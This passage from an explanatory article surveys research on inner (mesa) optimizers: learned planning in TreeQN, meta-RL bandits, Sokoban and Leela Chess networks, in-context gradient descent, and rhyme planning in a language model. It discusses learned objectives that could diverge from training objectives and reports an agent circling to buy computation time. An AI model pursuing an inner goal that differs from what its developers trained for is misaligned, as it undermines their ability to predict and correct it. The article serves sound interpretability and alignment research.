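| Left | 1 | Left | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Left | 1 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | Left | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Right | 0 | Right | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the agent takes the better second action each time, going left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 and going right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so right is better even though only left gives an immediate reward. TreeQN instead uses an average weighted towards the better branch, which gives 1.58 for left and 2.49 for right. With a strict maximum, the network would learn only from the best branch.

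Training adjusts the encoder and the transition, reward and value functions together to make the final estimates accurate, while the backup step is a fixed formula. TreeQN beat a version of DQN on a box-pushing task and several Atari games, and deeper trees often did better than shallow ones. But the design guarantees only that the tree has a branch for "left, then right", not that the branch predicts what happens after those moves. Farquhar and colleagues tried to make the predicted states more realistic by adding two training goals. Predicting the actual rewards improved performance, but matching the actual next states did not. They concede that TreeQN can also be viewed as a method with no real model of its environment, and that getting reliably readable plans out of it is an open problem.

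*Universal Planning Networks* (2018) describes another built-in planner, which receives an image of the present situation and an image of the goal. According to *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019), which builds on that work, the planner encodes both images as lists of numbers, starts with a random series of actions and uses a learned model to predict where they will lead. It measures the squared distance between the prediction and the goal, adjusts the actions by gradient descent to reduce it, and repeats.

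For example, a robot might start at position 0 on a line, with its goal at 3 and an initial plan of two movements, +0.5 and −0.5. The predicted end point is 0, so the squared distance to the goal is 9. The slope for each movement is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6, and a step one tenth that size raises both movements by 0.6, to +1.1 and +0.1. The predicted end point is then 1.2, and the squared distance falls to 3.24.

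The outer objective in *Universal Planning Networks*, imitating an expert's actions, differs by design from the inner one. Training changes the encoder and the model until shortening the distance produces the actions the expert would take. In a situation the expert never demonstrated, the planner would still reduce its learned distance, whether or not this led to sensible actions.

Hubinger and colleagues used TreeQN and Universal Planning Networks to illustrate what a neural network optimizer might look like. They thought a DQN agent with a flexible enough network could conceivably learn something like TreeQN's algorithm, and that training might produce an entire Universal Planning Network, including its gradient descent. As evidence, they cited recurrent networks that had learned optimization procedures.

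### Learning with frozen weights

In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a neural network to replace the usual rule for updating another network's weights. It receives the gradient of the other network's loss and outputs a change to each weight. Its training rewards it for reducing that loss. Because its task is to optimize, this is meta-optimization.

Two other groups used recurrent networks that choose their own actions. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) begins with the two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers. Each lever pays out with its own fixed probability, which the player doesn't know. The player has to use some pulls to find out which lever is better and the rest to play that lever.

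Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 memory units on 20,000 of these machines, giving it 100 pulls on each. They chose both probabilities at random for every machine and reset the network's memory between machines. Before each pull, the network received its last action, the resulting reward and the pull number. A fixed preference for one arm would not have helped, because each arm was equally likely to be the better one. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new machines.

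A much simpler network shows how this can work. Suppose its memory is a single number *h*, which starts at 0. After each pull, the network multiplies *h* by 0.9. It then adds 1 if the result favours arm A (A paid out or B did not) and subtracts 1 if the result favours arm B. It pulls B when *h* is negative and A otherwise. On a machine where B is better, the game might begin like this:

| Pull | *h* before | Arm | Result | *h* after |
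|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | Nothing | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | B | Payout | −1.9 |
| 3 | −1.9 | B | Nothing | −0.71 |
| 4 | −0.71 | B | Payout | −1.64 |

The first failure makes the network switch to B. By the third pull, *h* is low enough that a single failure at B doesn't make the network switch back. On a machine where A is better, the same network would usually settle on A. The weights, such as 0.9, stay the same, and only *h* changes. In the real experiment, the memory consists of many numbers, and training found the rule for updating them.

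During training, the reward is an input to the network, and the outer algorithm also uses it to adjust the weights. Once the weights are frozen, the reward is only an input. If someone then swapped the payout and failure signals sent to the simple network, it would tend to settle on the worse arm, and nothing would correct it.

Wang and colleagues' network did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, two well-known hand-designed methods, but worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal here. Without the reward as an input, the network did no better than chance.

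The learned procedure can also be highly specialized. In another experiment, one of ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm paid 5. For example, 0.2 meant the second arm. The network had five pulls and learned to start with the eleventh arm, although that arm paid 0.55 on average and a random choice among the other ten paid 1.4. It then used the remaining four pulls on the arm that paid 5. This strategy earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average, while trying the ten arms one by one and staying with the one that pays 5 earns about 11.

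Networks trained on machines with linked arms, where one arm paid out exactly as often as the other failed to, became specialized. They did well on other machines of this kind but worse on machines with independent arms. This is a failure of skill rather than evidence of a different goal, because the network draws the wrong conclusions from its results.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), named for reinforcement learning applied to reinforcement learning, used nearly the same method. An agent played several rounds in one environment and kept its memory between rounds. Training maximized its total reward over all the rounds, so the agent benefited from exploring early and using what it found later. On simulated slot machines with 10 arms, the agent collected an average of 83.5 payouts in 100 pulls, compared with 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice.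 With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, fewer than the approximation's 463.7.

Duan and colleagues investigated this gap by training the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins index. The trained network did as well as the index, so it was capable of the better strategy. Reinforcement learning had not found that strategy, which makes this an example of the reachability problem in a real system.

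They also placed agents in mazes with a hidden target. In small mazes, the best agent's successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first round and 39 in the second, so it was using what it had learned. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and started exploring again.

According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network trained to its optimum in this way mimics the best possible strategy for the training problems without further changes to its weights. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that RL² can in theory be separated into an inner and an outer stage of learning, although it consists of a single network.

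### The dispute over what the bandits prove

A 2020 post on an AI safety forum discussed later work by Wang's group and an interview with Matthew Botvinick, one of her co-authors. Botvinick described a second learning algorithm that had appeared without the researchers setting out to build one. The post presented this as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce inner optimizers.

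Rohin Shah replied that the result followed from basic theory. If an agent cannot observe something important, such as which arm gives more reward, its best policy must depend on what has happened so far. Reinforcement learning searches for good policies, so he argued that it is unsurprising when it finds one that uses memory. Shah did not mind calling this a learned learning algorithm, but he objected to treating it as evidence that the weights encoded a search, since the experiments measured only behaviour. Duan and colleagues had themselves described their set-up as a partly hidden problem that the outer training solves.

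Hubinger agreed that the work was not evidence about the internal structure of networks. A participant found this puzzling, because the 2019 paper had said that such research came closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible, since an experiment can come close to producing a mesa-optimizer without showing that it has produced one.

Another participant suggested that the network might follow a simple rule, such as usually choosing whichever arm had recently given the most reward and occasionally choosing at random. Gwern Branwen answered that researchers who study these networks think the networks do something more sophisticated, tracking the statistics that an ideal reasoner would need. But a network could track those statistics perfectly and still apply a fixed rule to them. The simple network above keeps one statistic, *h*, and acts on whether it is negative,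 much as a thermostat acts on temperature. A different network could store an estimate for each arm and pick the highest, which would be a small search. It might be hard to tell the two networks apart by watching them play.

According to the post, it is hard to imagine an agent reliably finding its way out of a maze without searching. The agent does search, but it does so by moving through the maze. It follows a single path and corrects it along the way, which is control in Demski's sense, and it doesn't need to compare routes internally.

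Wang and colleagues had already met this problem when they gave a network a version of the gambling task that Daw and colleagues had used to distinguish habit from planning. The network's choices perfectly matched what planning would produce, although the algorithm that trained it does not plan. But they suspected the network wasn't planning either, because a habit learner that represents the situation in the right way can make the same choices.

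Shah was right that the experiments show little about search. They show more about whether training will find a good policy when one exists. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, networks had to work out which of two unfamiliar pictures brought a reward. The researchers had chosen a task that required learning and supplied the necessary inputs, but even with the best design and settings, only 43% of training runs reached top performance.

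### Planning that nobody wrote or required

Nobody can do consistently well on a new bandit without learning from its payouts. Many other tasks can be done, to some extent, with or without planning. If an ordinary network trained on such a task plans, its training allowed the planning but didn't require it. Hubinger and colleagues thought chess might be an example. They wrote that if anyone could train a plain DQN agent to play it well with a reasonable amount of computation, the agent would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Wang and colleagues mention a 2007 experiment in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, a family of planning methods that build the solution to a problem from solutions to its parts.

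Researchers still make some design choices in such cases. To study planning, they choose puzzles that reward thinking ahead, and they may give the network extra time to compute. A result from Sokoban is therefore good evidence that training can find a planner when planning is useful, but weaker evidence about networks trained for other purposes.

An unsought inner optimizer would be one that developers found in a network they had trained for something else. Language models are the main candidates, because their basic training only involves predicting text. This case matters most for the worry about unintended optimization and is the hardest to establish.

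### Why the 2019 paper offered no example

Hubinger and colleagues chose to give theoretical arguments instead of a concrete example from deep learning. They expected inner optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also expected training to produce heuristics, because it used far more computation than running the trained network. Inducing an inner optimizer in an existing system would probably have required an artificial set-up. They also thought it would be difficult to tell whether a given network was an inner optimizer, because networks were hard to interpret and "optimizer" had no general, precise definition.

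The expectation about advanced systems and the point about computation are reasons to doubt that undesigned examples existed. Because of this doubt, a demonstration would need an artificial set-up, which limits what its success would prove about ordinary training. Even if a network did contain a search in 2019, people might not have recognized it, because networks are hard to interpret and there was no definition to go by.

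Doubts about whether inner optimizers exist have weakened most. Networks have become far more capable, so "more advanced systems" now exist. It is less clear whether an artificial set-up is needed, since that depends on whether a puzzle chosen for its difficulty counts as artificial.

The gap in computation between training a model and running it has narrowed for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. If developers train a model on 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes three times as much computation in training as in use, then training takes 30 billion times as much computation as writing a 1,000-token answer. If the model writes 100,000 tokens instead, the ratio falls to 300 million. The model then has a hundred times as much computation for each question, which allows a stronger inner search.

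Recognizing an inner optimizer has become easier but is still difficult. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from a network's internal activity, and they can change that activity to see whether the output changes. A probe alone can mislead, because the information it reads may not affect the output, like the scores in the minimax program that only displayed them. The problem of how to define an optimizer has changed least. Researchers still disagree about whether an optimizer must represent its objective, and whether a controller that compares nothing should count. They can still make progress by stating which test a network passes.

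### What a clean example would look like

In a clean example, the developers would have written no search procedure and would have chosen the task for reasons unrelated to planning or learning. Researchers would also have to find candidates and a criterion for comparing them inside the network, and show that this comparison determines the network's output.

Suppose a courier company trains a standard network to predict delivery times from a map. Researchers find that its activity contains times for two routes, 30 and 40 minutes, and its prediction is 30 minutes. This suggests that the network compares the routes and outputs the shorter time, but it might arrive at 30 minutes in some other way. To test this, the researchers change the stored 40 to 36. If the network outputs the shorter time, its prediction should stay at 30, whereas a weighted average of the two times would change. If they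 then change the 36 to 20, the prediction should fall to 20.

They would need to repeat this on maps outside the training data, in case the network had memorized which route was faster on familiar ones. They would also need to report how many networks they had examined. Wang and colleagues' bandit results are averages over the best five of 100 randomly chosen settings, and Duan and colleagues' maze figures come from their best run. Reporting the best results is a reasonable way to show what a method can do, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would give the same result.

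The courier network would be a clear example of an inner optimizer, though a weak and harmless one. Researchers would need further evidence to show that its inner objective differed from the outer one. They might find, for example, that it chooses the shortest route instead of the fastest. This would not have caused errors in training if the shortest route was always the fastest there. On a map where the shortest route was congested, the network would report the time for the wrong route.

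## Networks that learned to plan in Sokoban and chess

The courier company's network is imaginary, but researchers have run the same kind of test on real networks. The best-studied of these play Sokoban and chess. Both learned to represent moves well ahead of the current one, although nobody wrote a search procedure into them.

### A puzzle network with time to think

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. One wrong push at the start can make a level impossible to finish, which is why researchers often use the game to test planning.

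Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. The network saw a picture of the level and learned from reward alone, without being given a planner or a model of what its moves would do. It gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing a box off one, gained 10 for finishing the level and received a small penalty for every step. Later researchers who trained the same design set that penalty at 0.1, so finishing in 30 steps earned 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points and finishing in 40 steps earned 10.

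The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. To update a square, the network combines that square's numbers with those of the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The memory has three layers, and the network runs through all of them three times before each move, so it has nine rounds of computation to choose an action. It keeps its memory from one move to the next.

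After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. Guez and colleagues compared it with several other designs:

| Network | Built-in planner | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues' network | None | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | None | 96% |
| I2A, an "imagination-augmented" agent | Simulated futures | 84% |
| Network whose memory is not laid out as a grid | None | 74% |
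| ATreeC, a close relative of TreeQN | Tree of imagined futures | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Dynamic programming | 56% |

All three networks designed for planning solved fewer levels than the ResNet, even though the ResNet has no built-in planner. However, Guez and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves and had to adapt the value iteration network to Sokoban, so better versions of the built-in planners may exist.

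Guez and colleagues also made the trained agent stand still at the start of a level while its memory kept updating. With up to ten of these "thinking steps", it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. The network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve. The researchers judged planning by the agent's behaviour, including whether it benefited from more time, and did not look for a plan inside the network.

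### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and used probes to read its memory. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the level and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe had 160 adjustable numbers and received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. Probes given the picture of the board did much worse, so the information about future moves came from the network's calculations.

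Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows, which mostly trace connected routes from boxes to targets. Early in a level, the routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the map first shows a short route that turns out to be blocked and then a longer one that works. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the map predicted more accurately what the agent went on to do.

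To find out whether this map influences the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed its memory by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the long route's first move to the square where that route began. They counted the change as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

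| Choice in the level | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Two routes for the agent to walk | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Two routes for a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are for the third layer, where the changes worked best. In the first layer, the success rates were 94.6% and 56.2%. The effect of random patterns on the walking agent varied widely, so merely disturbing the memory can sometimes change the agent's path. Random patterns almost never made the agent push a box the long way round, so the second row is stronger evidence that the network uses the map.

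In concurrent work, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results on harder, standard levels. Their box probe correctly predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Changing the network's memory to redirect a box worked 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if success meant that the box could be redirected in at least one way that did not obviously ruin the level. Interventions using their probe for the agent's own movements worked much less often, at 7.1% and 20.7% by the same two measures. When they imposed a bad plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually replaced it with a better one.

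They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box. It loses points by doing this, but a standard accuracy score for the plan in its memory rises by 0.96 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained another version that lost fewer points for waiting than for moving, it replaced many of the circling steps with waiting. Training had apparently favoured circling because it gave the network more time to compute.

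### Building a route from both ends

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted results and selecting the best. In 2024 they found no evidence that the network stored several plans at once, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense.

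Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later revised this account in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which examined the same network's weights as well as its activity. Each of the network's three memory layers consists of 32 grids, called channels. They found that 59 of the 96 channels store future movements. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

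To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recalculate those channels from the current picture. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of this difference could come from erasing more channels, so they repeated the test on 37 path channels chosen at random. The share still fell by 41.3%, about four times as much as for the 37 other channels.

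The network builds routes with small blocks of weights, called kernels, that pass activity from one square to the next. In a simplified example, a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 6, so the agent has to push right from squares 1 to 5. The picture of the board first activates the "right" channel next to the box and the target. The kernels then extend both ends:

| Stage | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
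|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Right | | | | Right |
| One extension | Right | Right | | Right | Right |
| Two extensions | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Other kernels make a route turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight. Each kernel places activity where a push would take the box, so the kernels contain part of a model of the game, which the network learned without being given the rules.

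Walls produce negative activity. If a route runs into a wall, the same kernels carry the negative activity back along the route and weaken it, so another route can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this on a 20 × 20 level in which a route from the target reached a junction, took the wrong branch and hit a wall. The negative activity spread back to the junction, and the network switched to the other branch. When they made the activity at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

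The network can also hold two complete routes at once. In another level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the route with slightly more activity soon eliminated the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels, both routes remained active.

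They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, and the suppression between directions in most of them, so the finding is not an accident of one training run. However, the design, the game and much of the research team were the same, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-authored all three studies of the network's memory. The explanation is also incomplete, because it does not cover how the network switches between boxes or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which route it picks.

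### What the Sokoban network selects for

The Sokoban network passes the first of the three tests because it represents rival routes, and the third because changing the stored routes changes what the agent does. The second test, comparison by a criterion held inside the system, is harder to apply because the network doesn't store a route's score separately; the same activity that marks a route also determines whether the network keeps it.

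Taufeeque and colleagues liken this activity to a value function, a rule that estimates how good an action will be. Targets strengthen routes, obstacles weaken them, and the network follows the stronger route. The activity is a criterion in a loose sense, and this may explain why the earlier probe for a separate plan value failed. Whether it satisfies the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented".

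They also conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose learned value function differs from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the activity in the path channels does not reflect a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because the two ends of a shorter route meet sooner. To separate speed from length, they wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one, although six extra pushes would reduce the reward by at least 0.6 points. When they left the long route three squares from completion and the short one two, it chose the short one.

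This experiment shows how the network chooses between routes, but it is weak evidence of a different goal. A breadth-first search explores a maze one square further at a time in every direction and returns the first route that reaches the exit. That route is always the shortest, even though the search never calculates a length. If someone tampered with the program's memory so that a long route was nearly complete, it would return that route, and we would not conclude that it was designed to find long routes. The Sokoban network's choice looks similar, since in normal operation its criterion leads to much the same choices as the reward does.

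Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign. A network would clearly have a separate inner objective if it met a new kind of level and skilfully pushed boxes somewhere other than the targets, much as the maze agent heads for red objects. The longer-route experiment showed nothing like this, since both routes ended at the target.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built like AlphaZero. To study what its network has learned, researchers remove the hand-written search and examine the policy network, which receives a position and gives a probability for each legal move. Even without the search, the policy network has a rating of over 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site.

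The policy network is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in 15 layers. In each layer, 24 components called attention heads move information between squares. The network runs through its layers only once per position, so it has no equivalent of the Sokoban agent's thinking steps.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. Giving up the knight is a blunder unless the rook move follows. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network represents the rook's move when it chooses the knight's. They took 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not.

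For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original board while replacing its activity at one square with its activity from the altered board. In the tenth layer, doing this at the square where the player's second move would land, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Apart from that square and those where the board had changed or the first move would land, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

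The chess network also has an attention head that carries information from the square of the later move back to that of the first. Cutting this one link, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. A probe could identify the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

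These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but they do not show how often, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were hard to solve without looking ahead. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other chosen puzzles.

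A network could look ahead without searching, by representing one promising continuation and not comparing it to any other. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used 609 puzzles to test whether a network also represents alternative continuations. Disturbing the squares involved in one continuation often made the network switch to the first move of another. This suggests that it represents more than one line of play, as a search would.

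Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, although the probe's accuracy for that move was low. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other puzzles. In two types of puzzle, no single head made much difference. Leela's network may therefore contain several specialized ways of looking ahead instead of one general procedure like minimax.

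### Correct moves that the network does not play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network often works out the right move but doesn't play it. For each layer, they read off the move that the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but ranked another move first by the end. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

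Sandmann and colleagues used nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of them ended in checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe still identified the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

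The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To test this, they calculated which change in the network's activity would make it give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and applied that change near the end of the network. With the best setting, the network found the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

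The network may not have worked out and then suppressed the answer in all of the 71.7%, because the same change also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so making the network play more aggressively will solve some of them whether or not it has looked ahead. The repeated tests are better evidence of look-ahead. In puzzles where those tests detected it and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the link between the two squares removed that move from first place 29.9% of the time.

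The last layer still makes the network stronger overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670. Sacrifices usually lose in ordinary games, so a tendency to avoid them helps most of the time.

A learned habit that outweighs the result of looking ahead explains this tendency better than an inner objective of seeking safety instead of victory. The network has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

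The outer objective did not cause these failures either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies the network's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the network would have been trained to play the solution if these positions had appeared in training. The network failed to generalize what it had learned to unusual positions, and no second objective has been found.

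### The tests and the traces of design

| Test | Sokoban network | Leela's policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Are candidates represented? | Yes, as rival routes for a box | Probably, in some puzzles |
| Are they compared by an internal criterion? | Yes, if the strength of a route's activity counts | Not shown |
| Does the comparison decide the action? | Usually | Not shown; look-ahead affects the move but can be overridden |
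| Does an inner objective differ from the outer one? | Not shown | Not shown |

The Sokoban network is the stronger example of an inner optimizer, because researchers have traced how it builds alternative routes and eliminates all but one. For Leela, they have evidence that the network represents future moves and alternatives, but they have not found where it scores the alternatives against each other. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela partly resembles the program that runs minimax for display but chooses its moves by a different rule.

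The phrase "trained by reward alone" can understate how much people encouraged planning in these networks. Guez and colleagues chose games in which short-sighted play does badly. They gave the network repeated rounds of computation, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour learned search. They also gave it a memory laid out like the board, which suits a method that extends routes square by square.

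Leela's network is more directly connected to a planner. It learns from games that the engine plays against itself, in which a hand-written search chooses every move. For each position, the network learns to predict what share of the search's visits went to each move. If 600 of the search's 800 visits went to a knight move, the training target for that move is 75%. The network therefore learns to reproduce in one pass what the search needed hundreds of steps to work out. This makes its ability to look ahead less surprising than if it had learned only from wins and losses.

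Some of these design choices may not be essential. The 2024 Sokoban study and Bush and colleagues both report evidence of plans in a ResNet, which has no memory and no repeated rounds. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

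## Search and goals in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of ordinary text, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people or automatic checks approve of. They do not write a search procedure into the network. If training has produced one, developers sought it less deliberately than the Sokoban planner. Researchers have looked for search in how models learn from examples in a prompt, in how they prepare for words they have not yet written, and in the reasoning they write out before answering.

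### Gradient descent in the prompt

A language model that reads "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:" will probably continue with "chien". Like the RL² agents, it has learned a task with its weights frozen, in this case from two examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some have proposed that the network does it by running gradient descent on the examples as it reads them.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proved that a transformer can compute a step of gradient descent with a fixed number of layers. At about the same time, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues found in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that a single attention layer is enough. Such a layer multiplies numbers derived from each pair of tokens to get a weighting, then adds to each token a weighted sum of information from the others. Their construction omits the step in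 standard attention that rescales the weightings to add up to 1.

Suppose the hidden rule is *y* = 2*x*. The prompt gives two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict *y* when *x* is 3. Gradient descent could fit *y* = *wx* by starting at *w* = 0 and reducing half the average squared error. The slope at *w* = 0 is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = −5. A step 0.3 times the size of the slope raises *w* to 1.5, so the prediction is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

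The attention layer computes the same number without storing *w*. It multiplies each example's *x* by the new *x* and uses the result to weight that example's *y*. This gives (1 × 3) × 2 = 6 and (2 × 3) × 4 = 24, for a total of 30. Multiplying by the step size and dividing by the number of examples gives 30 × 0.3/2 = 4.5. A second layer can take a second step, which would raise *w* to 1.875 and the prediction to 5.625, closer to the true answer of 6.

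To see whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained one such layer on a stream of new regression problems and compared it with one step of gradient descent on 10,000 others. Their predictions were almost identical. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones so closely that an average of the two sets worked equally well. Networks with more layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient descent steps, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. The researchers called these networks mesa-optimizers, but limited their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

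These networks had been trained only on regression from examples, a task that requires a learning procedure. In a second paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) conceded that such training had "forced" in-context learning. They now trained transformers only to predict the next item in artificial sequences, where each item was a list of numbers produced from the previous one by a hidden rule. The early layers learned to store each item together with the one before it, which created pairs of inputs and answers. Later layers then behaved like a gradient-based optimizer fitting a rule to those pairs. The researchers had not supplied the pairs, but training still rewarded a network for inferring a rule from the earlier items in a sequence.

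Ordinary text is much less regular. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on natural data. Gradient descent on a batch of examples averages their errors, so their order makes no difference. LLaMA's predictions changed considerably with the order of the examples, more than under versions of gradient descent that can be sensitive to order.

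Shen and colleagues also trained copies of LLaMA on the examples by gradient descent and compared their ten most probable tokens with those from in-context learning. These lists overlapped less than two in-context lists did when only the order of the examples differed. Gradient descent on eight examples gave 42% accuracy at classifying news articles. It took 512 examples to reach 69%, which is comparable to in-context learning with far fewer. They suggest that in-context learning may work by identifying a task the model already learned in training. In the translation example, the model has been trained on plenty of French, and the two pairs would only indicate that the output should be in French.

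They left the question open because gradient descent might adjust a smaller model hidden inside the network, and they could not test every possibility. Their results are evidence mainly against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in every language model and on every task.

Researchers disagree about which algorithm even small networks trained on regression use. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which accounts for how quickly the slope changes. In the example above, the slope changes by 2.5 for each unit of *w*, so a second-order method would move *w* by 5/2.5 = 2 and find the rule in one step. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) required networks to output the rule itself instead of only a prediction.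 *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the gradient-descent proposal to classification, though its full title claims only that transformers "may" learn this way.

Learning algorithms count as optimizers under the 2019 definition, but a single attention layer is a doubtful case. Like the missile that steers by formula, it applies one formula without comparing options. A stack of layers that improves its estimate several times is a stronger candidate. Its inner objective would be to fit the examples in the prompt, which is close to the outer objective of accurate prediction. Such an optimizer would be of great scientific interest, but it would give little reason to expect a model to pursue goals in the world.

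### A rhyme chosen before the line

A model writing a rhyming couplet could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to improvise. They studied the model with a second network that approximates its calculations using 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognizable concept, such as rabbits.

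Researchers gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" and worded the rest of it to fit. They then suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", at one token of the prompt at a time. This had an effect only at the line break.

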